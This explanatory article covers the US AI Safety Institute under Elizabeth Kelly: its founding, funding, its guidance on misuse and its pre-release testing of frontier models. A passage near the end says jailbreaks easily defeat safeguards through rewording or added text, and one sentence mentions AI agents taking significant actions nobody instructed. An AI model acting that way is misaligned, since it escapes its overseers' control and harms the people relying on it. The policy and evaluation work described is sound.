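# Elizabeth Kelly and the building of the US AI Safety Institute

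## Who Elizabeth Kelly is and how the institute was set up

Elizabeth Kelly is an American lawyer and policy official who was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, from February 2024 to February 2025. The institute is a small government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and writes guidance for the companies that build them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science and measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce, and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Kelly now works at Anthropic, which develops such models.

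The institute had no power to make rules or to stop a company from releasing a model. Kelly argued that it could still make AI safer by testing models before release, with the developers' consent, and that safety would help the industry grow. She also wanted it to outlast the administration that created it and to work with similar bodies abroad. How much of this it could do depended partly on its resources: a respected host agency, a presidential order, a small staff and little money.

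### NIST, frontier models and the companies' promises

NIST has looked after American weights and measures for almost 125 years. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, its director at the time, Laurie Locascio, gave Congress some examples of its work in May 2024: its atomic clocks timestamp stock trades, its cryptography standards protect card numbers sent to online shops, and its investigations of collapsed buildings lead to better building codes. In January 2023 the agency published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told VentureBeat in February 2024 that NIST was "sort of the adults in the room" on AI standards. She thought the government chose NIST to house the institute because it wanted to put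 science ahead of politics.

The institute focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2023 and 2024 these included OpenAI's GPT-4, which could write prose and computer code on request. US government documents also use the term "dual-use foundation model" for a highly capable general model that someone could use to cause serious harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon.

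Before the institute existed, developers did most of the safety testing of these models. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to test their systems and guard against the risks they found. More companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to about 16. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who had spent nine months on the institute's staff, described the bargain in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). He said the companies would let the government examine their newest models before release, chiefly for dangers to national security, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but also for the ability to replicate autonomously. Reich took no part in the negotiations, but he doubted they had been difficult, because outside tests let a company say that it does not grade its own homework and might protect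 it from liability if something later went wrong. The government still needed people who could carry out the tests.

### Kelly's career and the 2023 executive order

Kelly studied at Duke University, took a master's degree in comparative social policy at Oxford and trained as a lawyer at Yale. Her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), lists a period in the Obama White House and then a business career. She was senior vice president of operations at United Income, a financial technology start-up, and became senior vice president of growth at Capital One Investing after the bank Capital One bought the company. She returned to government as an adviser to President Biden's transition team, then joined the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy, as a special assistant to the president working on financial regulation and technology. The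 record includes experience in writing policy and building a company, but no technical research on AI.

At the council, she helped draft the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to her biography, she played a leading part in its domestic provisions on competition, privacy, workers and consumers, and helped lead talks on AI governance with allied countries. An administration official told TIME in February 2024 that she had worked on the order from the beginning. These descriptions come from the administration she served, and she was one of several drafters. Conrad Stosz, whom she later hired, wrote the sections on the government's own use of AI, and Reich names the White House adviser Ben Buchanan as a chief architect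 of the whole order.

Kelly gave her own summary of the order in July 2024, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She divided it into three parts:

- Measures to spur innovation, such as money for research and efforts to attract and train skilled people.
- Measures on how people and organisations use AI. Here existing regulators already have authority, for example when a bank uses an algorithm to decide on a loan or an employer uses one to choose staff.
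- Attention to the frontier models underneath these uses. She placed the institute's work here, because the models were new and changing too fast for settled rules.

The order's one firm requirement for developers of frontier models was that they report to the federal government. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to disclose that the model existed, the results of its safety tests, how they protected the training process from theft and tampering, and who held the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does. Kelly said that most models then on the market had used up to about 10^25 operations. The threshold was ten times higher and aimed at the next generation of models.

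The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, collected the reports rather than the institute. It had the authority to do so under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government place demands on industry for national defence. The government was to keep the information confidential. In July 2024 the bureau had not yet finished the detailed rules. Kelly added that the institute would not limit itself to models above the threshold. Smaller, more efficient models, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were already becoming more capable, and she thought that what a model could do mattered more than its size.

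The order gave NIST a list of tasks, including guidance on several AI risks, but did not mention a safety institute. In a public interview in August 2024 with the Washington AI Network (2024), a group that holds events on AI policy, Kelly acknowledged that the institute was not in the order but called it "very much a creature of it". Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the institute in London at the start of November 2023, during her visit to the first global AI Safety Summit. Britain had already announced its own AI Safety Institute by then, as Reich notes (it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). The American institute was therefore created by executive decision, without a law of its own, a weakness that mattered later.

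### A start-up inside government

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly director on 7 February 2024. In NIST's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly said that the tasks in the executive order would come first and that she hoped to make the institute "a long-term asset for the country and the world". At that point, the public could see little of the institute beyond its director and chief technology officer.

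Kelly described the job as creating a nimble start-up within the government, and some of her early decisions followed from that. Before she got the post, she had told Raimondo she wanted an office in San Francisco, and she went on to open one. By August 2024 about half her team worked there, and the rest worked at NIST's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and at the Commerce Department's headquarters in Washington. The San Francisco office put the institute close to the AI companies and to the academics and civil society groups around them. It also helped with hiring, since many of the people she wanted lived in the area and did not want to leave. She said that offering Macs to recruits who had never worked for the government helped too.

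Raimondo added five people to the institute's leadership in April 2024 (Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Stosz joined in August.

| Name | Title | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Elham Tabassi | Chief Technology Officer | Associate director for emerging technologies in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory; led work on the AI Risk Management Framework |
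| Paul Christiano | Head of AI Safety | Ran OpenAI's language model alignment team; founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Adam Russell | Chief Vision Officer | Directed the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute; managed programmes at two government research agencies, DARPA and IARPA |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting Chief Operating Officer and Chief of Staff | Deputy chief operating officer of the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration |
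| Rob Reich | Senior Advisor | Professor of political science at Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of International Engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office |
| Conrad Stosz | Head of Policy | Main drafter of the White House memo on how federal agencies should manage AI |

Most of these people came from government or universities. Christiano was the one who had worked at a frontier AI company, and he was responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models. At OpenAI he had done pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's comparisons of a model's answers to train it towards the kind they prefer. He had also launched one of the first efforts to have outsiders evaluate frontier models. That effort later became part of the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

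A staff of this size could not cover every field in which AI might cause harm, so Kelly relied on a consortium of outside organisations. NIST had used such groups for decades. This one began work in February 2024, was open to any organisation that signed its agreement, and charged $1,000 a year. Locascio said in May that it had more than 200 members. Kelly reported 280 at the end of July and more than 290 two weeks later. The members included AI developers, hospitals, banks, universities, labour unions and civil society groups. Kelly set up task forces among them on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards (measures that stop a model from answering harmful requests). Members could comment on the institute's draft guidance and help improve its tests, but the consortium was an advisory body, and its growth is better evidence of interest in the institute than of the institute's capacity.

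### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, the technology site VentureBeat reported in *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. According to the article, they objected to his ties with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reason how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the related view that the long-term future of humanity deserves priority. They feared that these ties would damage the institute's objectivity. The article also alleged that the appointment came directly from Raimondo, and one source said that Commerce had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without anyone knowing.

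The sourcing was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with what it called direct knowledge. It did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave, and no letter or named objector appeared. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not answered its questions when the article came out. When Ars Technica returned to the subject in April, after the official announcement, the Commerce Department would not discuss staffing, and the reporters found no NIST employee who had spoken publicly of leaving. There is little evidence of a "revolt", though there was probably some unease and someone may have resigned quietly.

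NIST answered publicly only indirectly, through the April announcement, in which Locascio said she was very pleased to welcome Christiano and his colleagues, and Raimondo called them the best in their fields. Christiano's most useful defender was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He pointed out that the executive order specifically asked for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and he thought Christiano extremely well qualified for it. Kaushik also sympathized with the appointment's opponents, saying that NIST's reputation rested on careful measurement and that tests for the hypothetical risks of general-purpose models were new ground. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the appointment really drove out leading scientists.

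The personnel story reflected a disagreement about what the institute should study. Christiano had published rough odds for several bad outcomes, including a 22 percent chance that AI systems take over and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He explained that the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a calibrated model. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, considered them random. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that the fault lay with the order, which she thought had directed NIST to worry about fantasies instead of what people do with the technology. In December 2023, before Kelly arrived, House Science Committee members from both parties had also criticised NIST for planning AI safety research grants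 without announcing a competition, and had described the field's findings as often self-referential.

These critics raised a valid point about the state of the science. But Christiano's assignment was narrower than his published views, since the Commerce Department asked him to focus on capabilities that mattered for national security. Kelly described the institute's scope as broad, covering both present harms, such as fake sexual images and discrimination, and the danger of AI-assisted weapons.

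### The money

Chowdhury called the institute "an unfunded mandate" on the day of Kelly's appointment. A month later Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced that it would receive up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Christopher Szakal (2024) explained to NIST's advisory committee in *NIST Budget Update* that the agency could redirect up to $10 million to the institute from its existing research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million. Any of that money the institute received therefore had to come from other parts of NIST.

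A second $10 million came in July 2024 from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The General Services Administration justified the award in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) by saying that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed the grant but noted that it was a one-time payment. She told FedScoop that she and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had asked for another $10 million in the previous round of appropriations and had not received it (*New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*).

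Biden's budget request for 2025 was far larger. NIST's summary, *FY 2025*, lists an increase of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, while Locascio told Congress the figure was $50.0 million. IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration’s FY2025 Budget Proposal* gives $65 million for all of the Commerce Department's work under the order. The institute would have had to share any of these amounts with other AI work.

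It also had to compete for money with repairs to NIST's buildings. About 63 percent of the agency's research facilities fell short of federal standards for acceptable condition, according to a National Academies estimate that Locascio repeated to Congress. Roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and power failures were damaging equipment at the laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The 2025 request included $311.5 million for construction and repairs, about six times the sum for AI. William Thomas (2023) reported in *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* that the National Academies had found repairs would need hundreds of millions of dollars every year into the mid-2030s.

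The institute's funding was usually compared with Britain's. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, put the UK institute's budget at £50 million a year, or around $65 million, with dozens of technical staff already at work. Kelly's two sums of $10 million, one a ceiling and the other a single grant, together came to less than a third of that. UK AISI now gives its funding as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than 100. In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* that the United States had announced less money for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore, though the group conceded that the American figure looked middling when spread over a single year.

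Kelly described the institute's funding differently in different settings. When TIME asked her, for *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), about reports of mould, leaks and pests at NIST and whether she had what she needed, she replied that the institute "absolutely" had the resources to fulfil its mandate under the executive order. In August she had told the Washington AI Network that the work was resource intensive, that the president had requested "far, far more", and that with such sums the institute could address a broader range of harms and do more scientific research. Read strictly, the two answers are consistent, because she had enough for the tasks in the order but too little for her ambitions. She also told TIME that Congress could do more, and mentioned senators of both parties who thought the $10 million should have been $100 million. A serving director has reasons to sound confident when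 companies and potential recruits are listening.

Reich could speak more freely in March 2025, two months after he had left. He said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, and that the Commerce Department had to build it from "couch change" left in its budget. He overlooked the $10 million provision in the 2024 appropriation, but that provision only let NIST redirect its own money, so his description is close to the truth and a better guide to the institute's position than Kelly's answer to TIME. He said the staff was always very small, and he thought one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Stanford paid his salary throughout his time there, under a law that allows universities and foundations to lend people to federal agencies.

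## Her case that safety helps innovation, and a safety body that does not regulate

The institute had a small budget and no legal powers, so it needed AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. Kelly told them, and the politicians who controlled her funding, that safety would help the industry grow. At CSIS in July 2024 she said, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". She repeated this almost word for word to TIME, and that October she gave a talk at Stanford titled *How AI Safety Enables Innovation* (2024). The Commerce Department made the same argument. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, recalled in Frazier, Knight and Patja's *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (2025) that Secretary Raimondo "used to say this all the time".

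The argument has three premises:

1. People trust AI more when they have good reason to think it is safe.
2. People and organisations that trust AI use it more.
3. Wider use leads to more innovation.

Kelly offered no evidence for these steps at CSIS. Allen, her host, supported her with an analogy, saying that few people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. But he also described a top programmer who had found AI models of little use a year earlier and now worked with them all day, because they had become much better at writing code. Trust is therefore only one cause of adoption, and it probably matters more to a bank or a hospital than to a programmer who can check the output.

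Kelly also made a simpler version of the argument, that a serious accident would be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation. This version is easier to defend because it holds even if the public does not follow safety testing, as long as a disaster would frighten customers and governments.

### Why government, and at what cost in speed

Allen asked her why the government needed its own experts if companies already wanted safe products. Kelly replied that the stakes were high, the technology was moving fast, and national security and public safety were core government functions. Laboratories, universities and nonprofits were also producing competing best practices, and she wanted a single "gold standard". She also said the government had knowledge that companies lacked. Defence and intelligence agencies understood cyberattacks, and the homeland security, health and energy departments understood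 biological risks. Knight added that many independent researchers could not afford the computing power for thorough safety work.

In *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the Washington research institution Brookings argued that companies in a rush can neglect safety, and that only a government agency could bring together everyone needed. It also argued that governments should make sure companies have the right financial incentives.

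The point about expertise is the hardest to answer, because even a company that hires biologists cannot see most classified intelligence about people trying to build weapons. Brookings' point about incentives is also good, though it fits badly with Kelly's argument that safety helps innovation. Customers reward a company for products that are safe for them. They have less reason to care whether a stranger uses the same product to attack someone else, so protecting the public from misuse may do little for sales.

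Allen also raised the view that safety means slowing AI down, and mentioned the open letter that had called for a pause in AI research. Kelly said that she and Raimondo did not see safety and innovation as at odds, and that spending on safety had to keep up with development. Brookings later argued similarly that companies that rush untrustworthy models to market will scare customers away.

That may be true over several years, but safety work can delay a particular model. The institute's draft guidance advised developers to consider delaying or cancelling risky releases, and to halt development if they could not protect a dangerous model from theft. A company that took this advice would fall behind a rival that ignored it, at least until something went wrong for the rival. Kelly was in effect claiming that the long-term gains exceed such delays, but neither she nor Brookings estimated the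 size of the gains or the delays.

Her best historical example was aircraft safety, where other countries had adopted American requirements and the industry had prospered. She conceded at once that the institute issued guidance and best practices, not requirements. The example therefore supports the case for binding rules at least as much as it supports hers.

### What she meant by "not a regulatory organization"

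Kelly admitted that testing, guidance and research were an unusual combination for a government body. Allen would have expected to find the research at the National Science Foundation and the testing at something like the road safety agency. Kelly kept them together because, in her view, too many questions remained open. Research would produce better tests, the tests would show what failed, and the staff would revise the guidance accordingly. She thought a regulator would struggle to keep up with these changes. The institute also had no choice, because no law gave it the power to regulate.

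Allen suggested, and Kelly agreed, that guidance could still affect companies through their customers. A bank's chief technology officer might read the institute's recommendations, ask Google or Microsoft whether it followed them, and request proof before putting a model in front of the bank's customers. The federal government, as a buyer of AI, could do the same. Pressure from customers would then partly substitute for regulation. This should work best for risks that worry the customer. A bank has good reason to ask about fraud and data leaks, but much less reason to ask about biological weapons.

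In August 2024 Tammy Haddad, founder of the Washington AI Network, suggested to Kelly that she was both the industry's partner and its watchdog. "I wouldn't quite put it that way," Kelly answered, and said that everyone shared an interest in safe systems. But earlier in the interview she had said that outside researchers and companies' own evaluators should help hold companies to account. She wanted scrutiny, but she did not want the institute to police companies whose cooperation it needed. Her answer did not address what happens when a release would be profitable for a company but risky for everyone else.

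The institute did not certify models either. Reich said he worried about companies treating its tests as a stamp of approval, and that the staff were careful to explain that they examined a very narrow range of risks. This is a problem for the first premise, because it is unclear why the public should trust a model that the institute has tested but does not vouch for.

Kelly's answer was to ask developers to be more open. The institute's guidance urged them to publish what they had tested and how they protected their models, and she said this went further than most major companies had. Brookings pointed to a precedent at NIST, which since 2017 has evaluated facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, so that buyers can compare the algorithms.

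The precedent shows that voluntary tests can be useful without a certificate. But a facial recognition algorithm has one task and a measurable error rate, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. Knight told Frazier and colleagues that tests of an underlying model cannot guarantee the safety of products built on it, because safety depends on who uses those products and how. Test results are therefore likely to help expert buyers more than the general public.

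Advocates of binding rules object that a developer can ignore voluntary guidance without penalty. Some of Reich's remarks support them. He thought voluntary testing suited the companies, and he complained that each company made up its own version of red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws, and then put it on its website. As far as he knew, no company had abandoned the voluntary commitments by January 2025. That is good evidence that the commitments suited the companies, though it does little to show that the companies were constrained by them.

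Reich defended the institute by arguing that regulation needs technical standards first. Lawmakers could require digital watermarks on AI-generated images, for example, but nobody could enforce the law until experts agreed on what counts as a watermark. The institute was meant to inform the people who might write such laws. Kelly expected more countries to legislate and likewise wanted them to agree on measurements first. This defence is reasonable while the field is young, but it weakens as the standards improve.

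### The guidance on misuse

The institute's main attempt at such a standard was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or NIST AI 800-1, published as a draft on 26 July 2024. It covers deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as developing weapons, attacking computer networks, or creating sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The draft had seven objectives and 21 practices, mostly for the companies that first develop a model. The institute published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January.

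| Objective | What the institute asked of developers in July 2024 | Main change in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate misuse | Before building a model, list who might misuse it and how, estimate the harm, and forecast its abilities from similar models | Break each possible attack into steps and judge where the model would help |
| Plan for it | Decide what level of risk is unacceptable and make a roadmap for managing it | Match each expected capability to suitable protections instead of starting from a threshold |
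| Prevent theft | Work out who might steal the model, and guard its weights against outsiders and insiders | The objective now covers all unauthorised access, with the words "if necessary" |
| Measure the risk | Test for dangerous capabilities and have independent experts attack the safeguards | Test during training, after training and inside finished products |
| Manage the risk before release | Get evidence that safeguards work before relying on them; consider changing, delaying or cancelling a risky release | Consider changing or delaying the release |
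| Respond to misuse after release | Monitor use, practise responses, protect staff who report problems and researchers who act in good faith, and offer rewards for finding flaws | Take up concerns from the public as well as from staff |
| Be open | Publish regular reports on tests and safeguards, and share verified incidents with AI incident databases | Also share information about likely attackers and their methods |

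The first draft's advice on red teaming was demanding. To claim that attackers were unlikely to misuse its model, a developer had to show that a well-resourced red team had tried and failed. The team needed at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If it had less time or expertise than an attacker, the draft suggested that the developer make the team's task easier.

More than 70 experts commented on the draft. The software trade association SIIA wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for carrying them out. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), praised the draft but asked for a way to report incidents after release and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems. The first draft already advised developers to report incidents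 to outside databases but did not create its own reporting system.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes the institute made in response to the comments. The institute added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological risks, and cyberattacks. It gave advice to other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores, and adapted the practices for developers who let anyone download their models. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. For example, a model adds little risk if it repeats instructions that a would-be attacker can find through a search engine.

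The second draft is more practical and in places less strict. It no longer lists cancelling a release as an option, and a red team's independence is now one of several factors to consider. The institute also dropped its advice that developers disclose their practices to independent people with the power to hold them to account. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that supports open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger safety policy, also praised the draft in *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

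Kelly told CSIS that the institute would finish the document by the end of 2024, but the second comment period ran until March 2025, after she had left. An update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still described the document as a draft and an active project as of August 2025, and there is no sign of a final version since.

NIST has continued to publish voluntary guidance. In October 2026 it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The ten practices concern AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, a danger the misuse guidance does not cover. They include notifying the government, which is also voluntary.

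### Synthetic content and the other documents

NIST released four other products on the same day as the first misuse draft, which *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* summarises:

- The Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, with 12 risks and just over 200 actions for managing them.
- Advice on secure software development, including how to check training data for signs of tampering.
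- A plan for working with other countries on AI standards.
- Dioptra, free software that measures how much different attacks weaken an AI system.

NIST had also published a draft report in April 2024 on synthetic content, meaning images, sound, video and text that AI produces. It surveyed ways to detect such content and to show where content came from. Kelly told the Washington AI Network that these methods would be important for combating sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Such images were an old problem, but AI had made them easier to create and spread. She planned to finish the report by the end of the year and then issue guidance on the best methods. She warned, however, that the best way to watermark an image might change within six months.

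### How broad "safety" was

Kelly told TIME that the institute took "a really broad view of AI safety" that included privacy. Former staff describe a narrower focus. Knight said the early work concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that could help develop other AI models in harmful ways. Reich also called the focus relatively narrow, and thought this would help the institute survive a change of government.

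The documents support both accounts. The misuse guidance covered sexual-abuse imagery, but the July draft explicitly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) and referred readers to other guidelines. NIST's Generative AI Profile did cover hallucination and hate speech. Kelly's description therefore fits NIST's work as a whole better than the institute's own work.

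Brookings noted that NIST's own framework treats safety as only one part of trustworthiness, alongside qualities such as reliability, privacy and fairness, and called the name "safety institute" a misnomer. The institute concentrated on rare disasters, which fits Kelly's argument about accidents, but did less about the everyday problems that keep a cautious business from using AI. This affects her main argument, that safety helps innovation, because most people's trust in AI probably depends on whether it gives correct answers, treats them fairly and keeps their information private.

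### "We don't actually know which ones work"

At the Reuters NEXT conference in New York on 10 December 2024, Kelly said it was difficult for policymakers to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". She said that jailbreaks, ways of getting round a model's safeguards, can be easy, and that people could still tamper with watermarks too easily for the authorities to write guidance on them (Dastin, Li and Hu, 2024, *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux*).

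The institute had said much the same in its documents. In July it called methods for evaluating safeguards "nascent", and in January it added that the safeguards themselves were "often brittle". A model trained to refuse a harmful request would often comply if someone reworded the request or added text to it.

The admission weakens the first premise of Kelly's argument, because her "gold standard" did not yet exist for safeguards. If nobody knows which safeguards work, following the guidance shows that a developer has made an effort, but not that the model is safe. The bank's technology chief could get a satisfactory answer to every question and still buy a model that is easy to jailbreak.

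On the other hand, the admission strengthens the case for government research and gives lawmakers a reason not to require particular safeguards too early. It is less helpful to her claim that safety and speed go together. The institute had told developers to get evidence that their safeguards worked before relying on them. Without good ways to get that evidence, a developer that followed the advice would have to hold back its most dangerous models.

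Researchers now have more evidence. In August 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which reviews the evidence for five practices and describes the limitations of each. The practices are filtering training data, further training to make a model safer, monitoring its use, restricting access, and testing before release. Two months earlier NIST (2026) had announced a mathematical proof that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. A bank that took this approach would have to keep questioning its supplier for as long as it used the model.

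## Testing models before release

Kelly admitted in December 2024 that nobody knew which safeguards worked, but the institute could already measure some of what a new model could do. She wanted it to do this before the public got the model, while the developer could still fix problems or delay the release. This is called pre-deployment testing, and it was the first task Kelly named in both of her long public interviews in the summer of 2024.

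### Why Kelly wanted the government to test

Kelly's reasons for testing models before release were largely the ones she gave for having an institute at all: the stakes were high, national security was the government's job, its agencies had scientific and secret knowledge that companies lacked, and the field needed one common standard. At CSIS she also said that even some developers could not explain why their models produced certain answers, and that the abilities of new models kept surprising them. If that is right, a developer's forecast of what its next model can do is a poor substitute for testing it.

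She also told the Washington AI Network that the American institute had a unique role because the leading developers were American companies. The UK institute nevertheless began testing first, and by August 2024 it had tested one of Anthropic's models and shared the results with Kelly's staff.

The case for government testing is strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, because the government has secret intelligence. It is weaker for everyday errors such as bad legal advice, which a university or private laboratory can test for just as well. A common standard would not require government testing either, since the government could publish a method and let others apply it. Kelly thought the institute would write better methods if it also used them.

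Kelly wanted the institute to test any model that showed "a substantial increase in capabilities", whether or not it met the executive order's computing threshold. She pointed to the rising scores of efficient models on GPQA and MMLU, two sets of difficult exam-style questions. When Allen asked whether the institute would keep its focus on the 2024 frontier, she said its focus would change with the technology.

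Judging models by their capabilities is sensible because the danger comes from what a model can do, but it is harder than judging them by computing power. A developer can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone has tested it. The institute therefore needed developers to tell it which unreleased models were worth testing.

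### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

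NIST did not say that the institute could delay or block a release, or that the companies had to follow its advice. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST also did not define a "major" model in its announcement or say how long the institute would have one before release. The agreements may have been more precise, since Reich recalled that they detailed how the institute would get access and when it could share its findings.

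Kelly had led people to expect agreements with more companies. On 12 August she said the institute was putting agreements in place with "all the leading labs", and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Two weeks earlier she had told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on testing, but she was referring to promises such as the 2023 voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies whose agreements the institute announced in her time, and Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* named just those two when she left. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI announced others in May 2026. Meta's absence in 2024 mattered because Meta let anyone download its main models, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied.

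### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes published two joint tests while Kelly was director. The first covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before the release, so the companies could act on them in time. Customers could not read the findings until the institutes published them on 19 November, four weeks after the Sonnet release, and 18 December, almost two weeks after the o1 release.

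Each institute ran its own tests. In some, the model answered questions, a second model graded most of the answers, and a person checked the grading. In others, the model worked as an agent. Staff gave it a task, some software tools and a simulated computer, and it worked step by step until it succeeded or reached the step limit. Experts also watched the models at work. Before running the full tests, staff tried everything on a small set of tasks and corrected the problems they found.

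Both exercises covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards. The institutes compared Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. These comparisons help estimate the effect of a release, because a model that does no better than those already on sale probably adds little danger.

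The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best that people achieved) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
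| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The US institute tested the models' biology skills with multiple-choice questions about practical research work. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of them without special tools, but it improved with access to biology software and sometimes beat the experts. On the same kind of questions, o1 did about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

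NIST concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the existing models, except on cryptography challenges. But the version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their tests to help it recover from errors, and NIST warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) is inconsistent about o1's apprentice-level score on the cyber tests. The opening summary of those tests gives 46 percent, while the detailed results give 36 percent, the figure NIST used.

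### What a gap of one or four challenges proves

Most of these gaps prove little, as the American cyber test illustrates. It used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. In the o1 exercise, each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it.

Sonnet's 32.5 percent means that it solved 13 of the 40 challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. When the institute ran Sonnet again for the o1 report, it also solved 14. Sonnet's score rose more in the British tests, from 36 percent of the apprentice-level challenges in November to 46 percent in December, although Anthropic had not changed the model. Changes in the test software may explain part of the rise, which is also a reason not to read much into small differences.

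The o1 model solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, but the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap a great deal. The institutes reported a standard error with each score, which estimates how far the score would typically move with a different set of similar challenges. If a model solves a share *p* of *N* challenges, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1). For o1 this is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55/39, or about 8 percentage points, and for the comparison model it is 7.6 points. The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, which gives 29 to 61 percent for o1 and 20 to 50 percent for the other model.

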